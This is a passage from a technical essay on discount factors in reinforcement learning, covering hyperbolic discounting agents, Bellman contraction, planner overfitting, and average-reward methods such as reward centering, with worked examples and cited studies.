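In 1998 Weitzman made a parallel argument about interest rates. Suppose the return on capital will be either 1% or 7% a year for the next century, with equal probability. At 1%, £1 million in 100 years is worth about £368,000 today, and at 7% it is worth about £900. The average is £184,000, which is the value at a rate of about 1.7%. Discounting at the average rate of 4% would give only £18,000. Over longer periods the 7% case contributes almost nothing to the average value, and the effective rate falls towards 1%.

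In 2001 Martin Weitzman asked 2,160 economists what discount rate they would use and fitted a gamma distribution to their answers, with a mean of about 4% and a standard deviation of about 3%. Under this distribution, the rate for one extra year falls to about 1.2% a century from now. The formula for this rate is the same as the one for the expected hazard above.

The argument is less secure for interest rates than for hazards. Christian Gollier pointed out that we could instead average what £1 invested today will be worth in 100 years. That average is about £550, mostly because of the 7% case, and implies a rate of 6.3%. He and Weitzman later agreed that the effective rate does fall towards the lowest possible one if the interest rate, once set, never changes and the calculation allows for how much an extra pound is worth in each case. Hazards don't raise this problem, because the probability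 of receiving a reward is the average of the survival probabilities.

### Agents with other discount functions

In 2019 William Fedus and colleagues built an agent with hyperbolic discounting for *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*. The usual learning methods need a fixed γ, so they used the fact that a hyperbolic weight is a weighted average of exponential ones:

1/(1 + kt) = ∫₀¹ w(γ) γᵗ dγ, with w(γ) = (1/k) γ^(1/k − 1)

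The agent uses one neural network to learn values for several discount factors at once. For each action, it sums these values with weights that approximate w(γ), then takes the action with the highest total. In a small test world where each episode had its own hidden hazard, these hyperbolic estimates matched the true values better than estimates with a single γ did.

They also added the method to Rainbow, then a strong agent for Atari video games, and it often improved the scores. To find out why, they ran a version that learned the same set of values but chose its actions using only the largest γ. The two versions did not differ significantly across 19 games. The improvement therefore seems to have come from learning to predict rewards over several horizons rather than from acting on hyperbolic values.

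Schultheis and colleagues point out a flaw in the design. The agent uses the same weights at every step, as if the process had just begun, so it ignores the evidence provided by its survival so far. In their method, a state's value also depends on how much time has elapsed. They derive an equation for the best policy under any discount function and solve it approximately with a neural network. They also estimate an agent's discount function from its observed decisions. They test both methods on simulated problems.

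*Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) corrects the Atari agent in a similar way. It keeps the set of exponential values but changes their weights over time. After t steps, each original weight is multiplied by γᵗ and the weights are rescaled. If an agent starts with equal weights on discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99, more than 99% of the weight is on 0.99 after 50 steps. Bayes' rule gives the same result for an agent that starts with hazards of 10% and 1% per step as equally likely and survives 50 steps.

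They compared this agent with one that kept its weights fixed, on 50 Atari games with three runs per game. The corrected agent did better in 39 games, and the median improvement was 18%. Part of the gain could have come from knowing the time, so they also gave the clock to an agent with fixed weights. The corrected agent still did considerably better. This is good evidence that an agent with hyperbolic discounting should keep track of time. It doesn't show that hyperbolic discounting is better than exponential discounting for these games. Moghimi and colleagues consider a constant factor adequate when a long task needs strong measures to keep learning stable.

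For tasks without an end, one of their proposals is to follow the hyperbolic curve only until the one-step discount factor reaches a chosen limit below 1, then keep the factor constant. In terms of hazards, this means the agent's estimate of the danger never falls below a certain level, however long it survives. They need the limit because the usual guarantee that repeated Bellman updates converge fails as the one-step factor approaches 1, whether or not there is any danger.

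## What does a fixed discount factor do for a learning algorithm?

A fixed discount factor makes repeated Bellman updates converge, which is a purely computational reason to discount. It also lets the agent follow one unchanging policy. And it can lead to better policies, even by the standard of someone who wants to discount less or not at all.

### Why repeated updates converge

In the Bellman equation, every value depends on others we don't yet know. Value iteration gets round this by starting with any guess V and repeatedly replacing it with a new one, TV:

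(TV)(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

T is called the Bellman operator, and one update of every state is called a sweep. Suppose two guesses, V and W, differ by at most D in any state.

1. For a given state and action, the immediate reward is the same under both guesses, so it cancels when we subtract one bracket from the other.
2. This leaves γ times a weighted average of the differences between V and W. An average of numbers no larger than D can't exceed D, so the two brackets differ by at most γD.
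3. If no action's bracket differs by more than γD, the largest brackets can't differ by more than that either. So TV and TW differ by at most γD in every state.

An operator that shrinks differences in this way is a contraction. The Bellman equation therefore has at most one solution. If V and W both solved it, a sweep would leave them unchanged, so the difference D between them could be no larger than γD, which is possible only if D is zero. A solution exists because each sweep changes the values by at most γ times as much as the sweep before, so the values converge.

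After k sweeps, the largest error is at most γᵏ times its starting value. Cutting the error 1,000-fold therefore takes up to ln 1000/(−ln γ) sweeps, which is about 66 at γ = 0.9, 690 at 0.99 and 6,900 at 0.999. With γ = 1, we can prove only that differences between value estimates don't grow, so average-reward methods have weaker guarantees.

The algorithm often finds the best policy long before its values are accurate. For the bus engine at γ = 0.9, if both states start with a value of 0, one sweep gives 1 at low mileage and 0.2 at high mileage, far from the true 5.34 and 4.31. But with these values, replacing a worn engine is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.40 and keeping it is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.38, so the algorithm already chooses to replace it, as the best policy does.

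This happens because an error shared by all states doesn't affect the choice between actions. Mustafin and colleagues therefore measure the gap between the largest and smallest errors. Assuming a single best policy that leads to the same group of recurring states from any starting point, they prove that the gap shrinks faster than γ per sweep, and that it also shrinks geometrically for average reward. In the bus engine example, the gap shrinks by a factor of γ/2 per sweep once the plan for replacing worn engines stops changing. At γ = 0.999, cutting it 1,000-fold then takes about 10 sweeps instead of 6,900. The classical rate is still exact in the worst case, but a high γ often slows exact planning much less than that.

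Discounting is also a useful step in proofs about undiscounted problems. *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* (2026) uses a contraction to show that a discounted version of its equation, with a smoothed maximum, has a unique solution.

### One policy and one value per state

After one step of a discounted problem, the agent faces the same kind of problem again, with the weight on every remaining reward multiplied by γ. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which action is best, so the best action in a state doesn't depend on when the agent gets there. A policy that ignores the time, called a stationary policy, can therefore do as well as one that tracks it.

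If the manager instead doesn't discount and knows that the bus route will close after exactly 1,000 periods, the best action depends on how many periods are left. In the last period, the manager should keep a worn engine, since 0.2 is better than −0.5. With two periods left, the manager should replace it, since keeping it for both periods brings in 0.4, while replacing it brings in −0.5 + 1 = 0.5. The manager therefore needs 2,000 values instead of two.

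If an agent's discount weights aren't powers of a constant, its state has to include the elapsed time or the date.

A discount factor that depends only on the current state needs no such addition. *AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proves that the contraction, the unique solution and a best stationary policy all remain as long as the factor never exceeds some limit below 1. The proof covers a finite problem with one table entry per state and action, in which the agent also gets a bonus for some randomness in its choices.

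Stationarity saves data as well as memory. If the agent visits a state on step 3 and again on step 900, it can use both visits to improve the same estimate. If the state included the time, the two visits would update different table entries, and each entry would be based on less data.

### Less noise, more bias

Value iteration requires the transition probabilities. Without them, an agent has to estimate values from the rewards it receives, and a return that adds up many uncertain rewards is very noisy.

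If each reward varies independently with a variance of 1, and an action adds 1 to the reward k steps later, then the discounted return has a variance of 1/(1 − γ²) and the action raises its mean by γᵏ. The agent has to average about 1/[(1 − γ²)γ²ᵏ] returns before the standard error is as small as that effect.

| γ | Variance of the return | Returns needed if the effect comes after 10 steps | Returns needed if it comes after 100 steps |
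|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 43 | 7.5 billion |
| 0.99 | 50 | 61 | 375 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 510 | 611 |

An agent with γ = 0.9 needs about a twelfth as much data as one with γ = 0.999 to find an effect ten steps away, but it will practically never find an effect 100 steps away.

More data doesn't remove the bias. Suppose another action gives a reward of 0.5 immediately and a penalty of 1 after ten more steps. Without discounting, it is a bad choice. With γ = 0.9, the penalty counts as only about 0.35, so the agent prefers this action however many returns it averages.

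*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) describes the same trade-off for methods that adjust a policy directly by estimating which way to change it. A γ below 1 biases this estimate even if the agent's value function is perfect. A second parameter, λ, sets how much the estimate relies on observed rewards rather than on the value function. Like lowering γ, lowering λ reduces noise, but it adds bias only when the value function is wrong. In the experiments, the best λ was much lower than the best γ.

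Most algorithms also bootstrap, which means they update one estimate using another. They move their estimate of a state's value towards the latest reward plus γ times their estimate of the next state's value, so errors spread from state to state. If each update adds an error of at most ε, the contraction limits the total error to ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ). This limit is 10ε at γ = 0.9 and 1,000ε at γ = 0.999.

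Even this limit assumes a separate entry for each state. When a neural network represents the values, changing its estimate for one state also changes its estimates for others, and the contraction proof no longer applies. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that agents with neural networks still generally perform much more stably with γ below 1 than with γ = 1, even when the objective includes no discounting.

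### Planning with a faulty model

An agent can also use its data to build a model of its world, then plan as if the model were exact. Suppose it can give up 1 unit of reward to attempt an upgrade which, if it works, adds 0.1 to every later reward. At γ = 0.99, a working upgrade is worth 0.1 × 0.99/0.01 = 9.9. The true chance of success is 2%, so an attempt is worth about 0.2, and the agent shouldn't make it.

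But suppose that one of the five recorded attempts happened to succeed. The agent then estimates the chance of success at 20%, values an attempt at 1.98, and makes the attempt. If it plans with γ = 0.9 instead, even a guaranteed upgrade is worth only 0.9, so the agent doesn't try, and does better when we evaluate it with γ = 0.99.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, treat this as overfitting, in which a learner fits accidents in its data. They separate the evaluation factor γₑ, which belongs to the goal, from the factor γ that the agent uses for planning. The planning loss is the most value, judged at γₑ in the real world, that the agent can lose in any state by following its plan instead of the best policy. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − p,

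loss ≤ R(γₑ − γ)/[(1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)] + [2R/(1 − γ)²] × √[ln(2SAN/p)/(2n)]

Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and n the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state. Rewards lie between 0 and R, and the agent knows the reward function. N is the number of policies that are optimal at discount factor γ for some set of transition probabilities.

The first part of the bound is the loss from neglecting distant rewards. It equals R/(1 − γₑ) − R/(1 − γ), the difference between the largest possible returns at the two discount factors. With R = 1 and γₑ = 0.99, it falls from 99 at γ = 0 to 90 at γ = 0.9 and to zero at γ = 0.99.

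The second part is the loss caused by errors in the model. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because values can be that large, and another because errors accumulate over the steps of a plan. N appears because the planner picks whichever policy looks best in the model, and that choice is safe only if the model is fairly accurate about every policy the planner might pick.

N, the number of candidate policies, never falls as γ rises, because a policy that is best at one factor is also best at a higher factor in a slower version of the same world, where the agent sometimes stays put for a step. At γ = 0, unless there are ties, the only candidate is the policy that takes the largest immediate reward in each state. With ten states and two actions, there are 1,024 possible policies, and at least 256 of them are candidates once γ is close enough to 1.

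Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random MDPs of that size, with γₑ at 0.99. For each MDP, they generated 1,000 datasets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 ten-step runs, and planned with discount factors from 0 to 0.99. On average, the best planning factor was between 0.4 and 0.65, and it rose as the agent got more data. So an agent can do better by the evaluator's standard if it plans with a lower factor than the evaluator's.

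The best factor depends on the data, so the agent can't know it in advance. Jiang and colleagues got close to the lowest loss at every data size with cross-validation, which tests plans made from one part of the data on the rest.

A similar pattern appeared when the model was exact but the agent had too little computing time to search it fully. In a simulated rock-sampling task, the best search depth was always intermediate, and it grew as the number of simulated runs rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

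*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) replicated the result on random MDPs and examined how tight the bound is. With randomly drawn transition probabilities, the number of different best policies grew gradually with γ, so each small reduction in γ rules out a few more policies. But the bound was lowest at γ = 0 for any n below 50,000, and at γ = 0.99 for any n above 900,000, whereas agents that had observed at most 500 steps in total did best at intermediate factors. The theorem therefore explains why a lower factor can help, but the bound is far too loose to use for choosing one.

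Arumugam and colleagues also kept γ at 0.99 and had the agent plan as though it would sometimes act at random. Intermediate amounts of randomness worked best, and the best amount fell as the data grew, roughly the reverse of the results for γ. They found the same pattern when they limited the complexity of the policy in a simulated spacecraft landing. So the benefit doesn't depend on giving less weight to later rewards. Lowering γ is one of several ways to keep a planner from relying too much on its model.

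### A lower factor as a penalty

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, found an exact equivalence for agents that learn values without building a model. In temporal-difference learning, an agent that moves from state s to s′ and receives r changes V(s) in proportion to the error r + γV(s′) − V(s). We can rewrite this error in terms of the evaluation factor:

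r + γV(s′) − V(s) = (γ/γₑ) × [ (γₑ/γ)r + γₑV(s′) − V(s) − ((γₑ − γ)/γ)V(s) ]

The last term pulls V(s) towards zero. Adding a penalty of λV(s)² to the quantity the agent minimises, with λ = (γₑ − γ)/(2γ), produces this term. Learning with γ is therefore the same as learning with γₑ plus this penalty, if we also multiply the rewards by γₑ/γ and the learning rate by γ/γₑ. With γₑ = 0.99, λ is 0.05 at γ = 0.9 and 0.49 at γ = 0.5. Statisticians often use such penalties, called regularisation, to keep a model from fitting noise.

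In small random grid worlds, lowering the discount factor γ made value estimates more accurate when data was scarce, and a standard penalty on parameter size helped about as much. Both helped more when the agent had visited states evenly and when it moved slowly between parts of the world.

Amit and colleagues then trained simulated robots for at most 200,000 steps and judged them on their undiscounted return over 1,000 new episodes. Discount factors of about 0.99 did best with 200,000 steps, but lower factors generally did better with fewer steps, such as 0.8 for one four-legged robot. This is stronger evidence than the results on random MDPs, because the evaluation weighted all rewards equally and the agents used neural networks. However, the results varied a lot between tasks, and sometimes the standard penalty helped more.

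Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Discount Regularization*, give another interpretation for an agent that plans with a model. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 produces the same policy as keeping it at 0.99 and assuming that, on about 9% of steps, the next state is drawn from a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the current state or action. These possible jumps add the same amount to the value of every action, so they don't change which action is best. They resemble the random resets of Pla and colleagues, but they don't have to happen in the real environment. Planning assumes them because the model's predictions are unreliable far ahead.

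This interpretation also shows what is wrong with using a single factor. The lower γ works like adding one imaginary observation for every ten real ones, so an action tried 1,000 times gets 100 imaginary observations, while one tried ten times gets only one. A sensible correction would add more to rarely tried actions, since the agent knows least about them. Rathnam and colleagues got better policies by setting the strength of the correction separately for each state and action in the model. Their versions for agents without a model did worse than a single global setting.

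Lowering γ may not help if the data is good enough. In *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez (2021) tested a lower γ and two other corrections in a world with a small reward at one end and a large one at the other. When more of the data came from the best policy, none of the three improved on the uncorrected plan.

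### When a short horizon costs little

Even with a perfect model, how much reward an agent loses by planning with a low γ depends on the problem. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, identify features that limit this loss, such as actions having little effect on the next state. If actions have no effect on it, as when a film recommendation doesn't influence what the viewer wants next, an agent with γ = 0 loses nothing.

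In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2024) combine such features with model error in a new bound, which is tighter than the 2015 bound when the model is accurate enough. They also study agents that can't fully see their state, by making some states look the same in 10,000 random ten-state MDPs. The fewer states the agent could tell apart, the lower the Blackwell threshold tended to be, so a shorter horizon was enough to find the best available policy.

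In another experiment, agents were trained to balance a pole on a cart using discount factors from 0 to 0.98. The highest factor did best when the sensors were accurate. With moderately noisy sensors, lower factors, which shorten the agent's horizon, could do better than higher ones. With very noisy sensors, no agent learned the task.

### Varying the factor

Recent work keeps the trade-off between bias and variance but increasingly drops the single global discount factor. *OPRIDE* (2026) learns from a fixed dataset and people's preferences between pairs of behaviours. It lowers γ only where the agent's value estimates vary most, on the grounds that the learned rewards are probably too high there.

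Wang and colleagues train a small neural network to set the discount factor, γ, between 0.9 and 0.999 for each state. Rewarding the network for accurate predictions fails because it can make prediction easier by lowering γ, which reduces the weight of the uncertain future. One version trained in roughly this way ended up at 0.9 everywhere in all three test environments. On a simulated walking task, it scored 616, compared with 5,371 for a fixed factor.

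They solve this by comparing the network's one-step estimate with a return over several steps, calculated with a separate factor that the network can't directly change. This version scored 6,908 on the walking task. Another adaptive method scored 6,606, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on their particular training rule. They also report statistically significant gains in a four-week trial on a logistics company's live recommendation system.

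### Where a lower factor fails

A low γ protects the upgrade-buying agent from being misled by a lucky run of successes, but it also stops the agent from learning that an upgrade is worthwhile. If the true chance of success were 20%, the agent should buy the upgrade at γₑ = 0.99. An agent that plans with γ = 0.9 would refuse even a guaranteed upgrade, so no amount of data would change its decision.

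*Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) reports a case where even a discount factor γ of 0.99 was too low. All the agents it compares did badly on a set of long tasks with rare rewards, and all improved when γ rose to 0.999. A reward 500 steps away has a weight of 0.007 when γ is 0.99 and 0.61 when γ is 0.999.

Raising γ can help an agent plan far enough ahead but make learning less stable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) found this with an agent that learns to adjust another algorithm's settings while that algorithm runs. With rewards adjusted during training, the agent learned good policies fastest and most reliably at the default γ of 0.99.

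## Does discounting fail in tasks that never end?

In several of the experiments above, researchers judged an agent by a different standard from the discounted sum it was maximising. Naik and colleagues make the stronger criticism that in continuing tasks, such as routing internet packets or controlling the temperature of a data centre, the usual discounted objective often fails to define a best policy at all. One of them, Richard Sutton, also co-wrote a standard textbook that makes the same argument. The problem arises with function approximation, which means representing values or policies with a limited model, such as a neural network, instead of a table with one entry per state. Large tasks require function approximation.

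### No best policy for a limited model

A policy is usually defined as optimal if its discounted value in every state is at least as high as any other policy's. If one policy is better in some states and worse in others, neither ranks above the other, so the ranking is only a partial order.

The gaps in the ranking don't matter when a table stores the policy. Richard Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus proved in 1959 that some policy is best in every state, and a table can represent that policy because it sets the action in each state separately. A model with fewer parameters than states usually can't, because changing its action in one state also changes its actions in others.

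The bus engine can illustrate the problem. Suppose the manager can't read the mileage and keeps no records, so the only choice is a single probability of replacing the engine each period, whatever its condition. At γ = 0.9:

| Chance of replacing | Discounted value, low mileage at start | Discounted value, high mileage at start | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.45 | 2.00 | 0.200 |
| 9% | 3.60 | 2.37 | 0.257 |
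| 15% | 3.54 | 2.44 | 0.272 |
| 18% | 3.46 | 2.42 | 0.274 |

The best probability of replacing the engine is about 9% if it starts with low mileage and about 15% if it starts with high mileage, so no single probability is best for both. If the manager could read the mileage, replacing only worn engines would be best from either start.

Average reward gives each policy a single number, which is highest at about 18%. It settles the cases that discounting leaves open, but it can also disagree with discounting when the discounted values from both starts favor the same policy. Moving from 15% to 18% lowers the discounted value from both starts but raises the average reward, because the manager then has a low-mileage engine 31% of the time instead of 26%.

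### Why γ drops out of the average

To get one number from the discounted values, we could average them over states, weighting each state by the share of time the policy spends there in the long run. Call that share d(s), the policy's average reward r̄, and the weighted average J:

J = Σ d(s) V(s)

Naik and colleagues point out that γ has no effect on how J ranks policies. The derivation takes three steps:

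1. By the Bellman equation for a fixed policy, each V(s) is the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state.
2. Averaged with the weights d(s), the immediate rewards come to r̄.
3. If the current state follows the long-run shares, so does the next one. The values of the next states therefore average J again.

So J = r̄ + γJ, which gives

J = r̄/(1 − γ)

Changing γ multiplies every policy's score by the same number. For the manager who replaces 18% of the time, the weighted average is 0.305 × 3.46 + 0.695 × 2.42 = 2.74, which is 0.274 divided by 0.1.

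Another way to see this is to follow a single reward. It has weight 1 in the return that starts just before it, γ in the return that starts one step earlier, γ² in the return that starts two steps earlier, and so on. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ) for every reward. The argument works for any fixed weights on delay that have a finite sum, so it doesn't cover hyperbolic weights.

### One now or two later

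An agent that maximises discounted value may not maximise average reward, depending on its γ. Naik and colleagues give a simple example in which the agent has a choice in only one state. Going left brings a reward of 1 at once, and going right brings a reward of 2 after five steps. Either way, the agent then returns to that state and chooses again.

Suppose each loop takes five steps, with the left loop's reward of 1 arriving on the first step and the right loop's reward of 2 arriving on the last, which is discounted by γ⁴ in the first pass. Going left forever is worth 1/(1 − γ⁵), and going right forever is worth 2γ⁴/(1 − γ⁵). The two are equal when 2γ⁴ = 1, so the agent goes left if γ is below about 0.84 and right if it is above. The average reward is 0.2 per step on the left and 0.4 on the right, so an agent with γ = 0.8 goes left and earns half of what it could.

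The identity still holds, as the values along each loop at γ = 0.8 confirm:

| Position in the loop | Value if the agent always goes left | Value if the agent always goes right |
|---|---|---|
| At the choice | 1.49 | 1.22 |
| After 1 step | 0.61 | 1.52 |
| After 2 steps | 0.76 | 1.90 |
| After 3 steps | 0.95 | 2.38 |
| After 4 steps | 1.19 | 2.97 |
| Average | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The averages are 0.2/(1 − γ) and 0.4/(1 − γ), as expected. But the agent compares the two values at the choice, not the averages. Left has the higher value there, so the agent never reaches the states just before the larger reward. An algorithm could instead maximise the average of the discounted values, and γ would then be only a tuning parameter. Common algorithms don't do this. Q-learning, for example, estimates a value for each action in each state and picks the action with the highest value.

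At γ = 0.8, going left is the better policy from every state, and a table can represent both policies, so the result isn't caused by a limited model. As with the neglected bus engine, going left is a mistake only if γ is a device rather than part of the goal.

### Does a starting distribution rescue the objective?

An obvious reply to the objection that no best policy exists is to fix the probabilities with which the agent starts in each state and average its discounted values using those probabilities. Every policy then has a single score. If half of all engines start with low mileage, for example, the manager who can't read the mileage should replace engines 12% of the time.

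Naik and colleagues answer that this gives undue importance to the early part of the agent's life, since in a continuing task the agent may never return to its starting states or to anything like them. They also consider other fixed weightings of states, which they accept could be useful in certain applications. But someone would have to tell the agent which states to care about, and they regard this as an extension of the usual problem.

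I think the reply refutes the claim in the paper's title, that discounted reinforcement learning is not an optimization problem, because it is one when the starting probabilities are fixed. The two sides still disagree about whether the objective is worth pursuing, and the paper's case against it is strong for the tasks it considers. At γ = 0.99, all but 0.004% of the weight falls on the first 1,000 steps. If the controller of a data centre acts once a minute, its score depends almost entirely on its first 17 hours. This would do no harm if a table stored a separate action for each state, because the policy that is best from the start would also be best later on, but a limited model may have to do worse in later states to do better in early ones.

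Their answer is much weaker if the process actually restarts, as in the random resets described earlier. The agent then keeps returning to its starting states, and the discounted value is proportional to an average reward. Their answer is also weaker against a designer who thinks early rewards matter more.

Raising γ makes the starting state less important. At γ = 0.99, the manager's two best probabilities are 17% and 18%, so the conflict almost disappears. But a high γ brings back the earlier problems of an unknown threshold and less stable learning.

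### Learning the average reward directly

An average-reward algorithm compares states by their differential values. A state's differential value, the bias described earlier, is the expected sum of (reward − r̄) from that state on. This sum is finite if the effect of the starting state fades fast enough.

For a manager who can read the mileage and replaces worn engines, the average reward r̄ is 0.5. The differential values are 1/3 at low mileage and −2/3 at high mileage, so a fresh engine is worth 1 more than a worn one. Replacing a worn engine gives −0.5 − 0.5 + 1/3 = −0.67, and keeping it one more period gives 0.2 − 0.5 − 2/3 = −0.97. The manager can therefore conclude, without using γ, that the worn engine should be replaced.

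A learning agent has to estimate both the differential values and r̄. Naik (2024), in *Demystifying Discounting*, a guest lecture, sets the average-reward version of Q-learning beside the ordinary one. After an agent takes action A in state S, receives R and arrives in S′, the two algorithms add a small multiple of these errors to their estimate Q(S, A):

- Discounted: R + γ maxₐ Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)
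- Differential: R − R̄ + maxₐ Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)

The agent uses the same error to adjust R̄, its running estimate of the average reward. It doesn't use a plain running average of the rewards because that would measure the policy that produced the data, which may differ from the one the agent is learning about.

Suppose the manager has the right differential values but estimates R̄ as 0.3 instead of 0.5. With a worn engine, the error is −0.5 − 0.3 + 1/3 + 2/3 = 0.2. With a fresh one, it also averages 0.2, so the correction is right however often each kind of engine appears in the data. But the difference between the reward and R̄ is 0.7 with a fresh engine and −0.8 with a worn one, so a running average of rewards would depend heavily on how often each kind appears.

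### Reward centering

Subtracting the average reward also helps algorithms that keep γ. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, start from a result of Blackwell's that splits a discounted value into three parts:

V(s) = r̄/(1 − γ) + (differential value of s) + (an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1)

The first part is the same in every state, so it doesn't help the agent choose actions, but it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. In their example, an agent moves round a ring of three states, collecting rewards of 3, 0 and 0. At γ = 0.99 the values are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. A neural network with a 2% error in each value can easily put them in the wrong order. If we subtract the average reward of 1 from every reward, the values become 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01.

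In a test of centering with Q-learning, an agent accepted or rejected jobs for a limited number of servers. At γ = 0.999, the values it learned were typically around 1,434 without centering and 0.51 with it. Without centering, performance got worse when γ was close to 1. Centering prevented this, even at γ = 1. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best in a continuing task, but it disrupted ordinary Q-learning, though not the centered version.

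Centering might also make it easier to change γ during training. The agent can use its estimate of the average reward to recalculate at once the large part of the value that all states share, so it only has to learn small corrections. Naik and colleagues suggest starting with a low γ while the agent knows little and raising it later.

Centering doesn't carry over to episodic tasks. If an agent receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal, it should hurry. Centering subtracts the average reward of −1, so every reward becomes 0 and the agent has no reason to reach the goal quickly.

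### Tests on simulated robots

Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, tested four discounted algorithms (DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO) on 15 tasks with simulated robots. They scored each policy by how much its average reward exceeded that of acting at random. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 lowered performance in 53 of the 60 combinations of task and algorithm, though some of the differences were not statistically significant. Adding 100 to every reward severely hurt performance in almost all combinations.

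They then added reward centering. The table shows the effect of the higher γ on one hard task, controlling a humanoid robot that the simulator resets when it is about to fall. It also shows the average gain from centering. The last column excludes Swimmer, a swimming-robot task.

| Algorithm | Humanoid, γ raised to 0.999 | Gain from centering, 15 tasks | Gain without Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | −75% | 51% | 28% |
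| TD3 | −53% | 22% | 17% |
| SAC | −68% | 158% | 7% |
| PPO | −42% | 9% | 7% |

SAC's average gain of 158% comes almost entirely from Swimmer, where centering improved its result by 2,273%. Centering rarely hurt performance, but its other gains were mostly modest. On six Atari games, it improved DQN, a deep version of Q-learning, by 11% on average.

A high γ still reduced performance in many of these tasks after centering, though less sharply. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) found the same in some tasks with its own version of SAC. The 2024 results on smaller problems had suggested that centering would make γ nearly harmless, but it doesn't on harder ones, so large values can't be the only reason that learning with a high γ is difficult.

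Agents also struggle in endless tasks for reasons other than discounting. Wan and colleagues let the simulator return the robot to its starting position at random, at most once every hundred steps on average. This improved SAC's result by 201% on a task in which the robot has to stand up. Without resets, agents got stuck in poor positions or drifted into ones they had never seen. In Swimmer, one of the robot's angles could grow without limit. Recording each angle as a position on a circle improved SAC's result more than tenfold, with no change to the task or the objective.

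All of these algorithms discount. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic*, adapted SAC to maximise average reward instead, so there is no γ to choose. They also used Swimmer to argue against γ, because ordinary SAC does badly on it at the usual value of 0.99. SAC can solve the task with a carefully chosen γ, but its performance is very sensitive to small changes in that value. On a set of simulated robots, their algorithm learned faster and finished with higher scores than three earlier average-reward algorithms.

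That comparison doesn't measure the benefit of giving up discounting, since none of the four algorithms used it. Adamczyk and colleagues cite earlier work in which average-reward algorithms beat their discounted counterparts, especially on long tasks, but the researchers who ran those tests were introducing the new algorithms. Some tuning also remains, because the designer must decide how large a penalty to give a robot when it falls and has to start again. Earlier algorithms used a fixed penalty of 100, which is severe in one task and trivial in another. Adamczyk and colleagues tie the penalty to the rewards the agent has recently received, but note that no one knows how to define the best penalty.

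### Why discounting has survived

Without γ, Bellman updates are no longer a contraction. The Bellman equation also has infinitely many solutions, since adding the same number to every differential value gives another solution. The added number doesn't affect which action is best, but the estimates can drift during training, and convergence becomes harder to prove.

Tian, Paschalidis and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning*, review the limits of earlier average-reward proofs, even for the simpler task of evaluating a fixed policy. Some don't cover methods that store each state's value in a table. Others allow the final answer to depend on the random data the agent saw. The paper's own method always converges to the same answer. The data it needs grows with the square of a measure of the problem's difficulty, as in the discounted case, whereas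 most earlier average-reward guarantees required data that grew with the fourth power. The main version of the method needs two independent streams of experience.

Guarantees for finding a good policy are also weaker without discounting, although they are improving. Jiao, Woo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning* that Q-learning can halve the error in its estimate of the best average reward with about eight times as much data. An earlier analysis of a similar method gave a factor of 32. The 2026 algorithm still uses a discount factor, γ, which changes on a schedule during learning, but its goal is to maximize average reward without discounting. The proof assumes that the agent can sample every action in every state from a simulator.

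Many proofs also assume that the agent can recover from any mistake. In *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs*, Arda and Eryilmaz (2026) obtain fast convergence, including for some limited models, if the agent keeps returning to every state under every policy. Even the bus engine problem violates this condition, because a manager who never replaces a worn engine never sees low mileage again. Arda and Eryilmaz discuss how to relax the condition. Discounted values are well defined without it, but they point out that many discounted guarantees become useless as γ approaches 1, so average reward requires a separate theory.

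Permanent damage is a more serious case. *Reinforcement Learning for Continuing Problems Using Average Reward* (Naik, 2024) gives the example of a Mars rover that breaks a sensor on a rock and has to manage without it on every later trip. The highest average reward the rover can reach then depends on what has already happened, so a single r̄ no longer applies to all states.

Average reward also ignores any finite gain or loss, as we saw with the streams that differed only in their first reward. Differential values do reflect such a gain, so an algorithm that uses them may well collect it, but the objective doesn't require this. The problem is worse with a limited model, because states that the agent passes through only once have no weight in the long-run average, and behaving badly in them doesn't lower it. An objective based on a starting distribution gives early life too much weight for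 a long-lived agent, while average reward gives it none, so neither suits a rover that has to land before it can explore.

Naik thinks another likely reason average reward is less common is that discounting also works in episodic tasks, which most researchers in the field study. As a result, more methods have been developed for discounting. *Distributional* reinforcement learning, which predicts the whole range of possible returns instead of their mean, existed only in discounted form until *A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extended it to average reward. The monograph *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) still deals mainly with discounted and finite-horizon problems and leaves average reward for future work.

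## Do axioms of rational choice support a single fixed discount factor?

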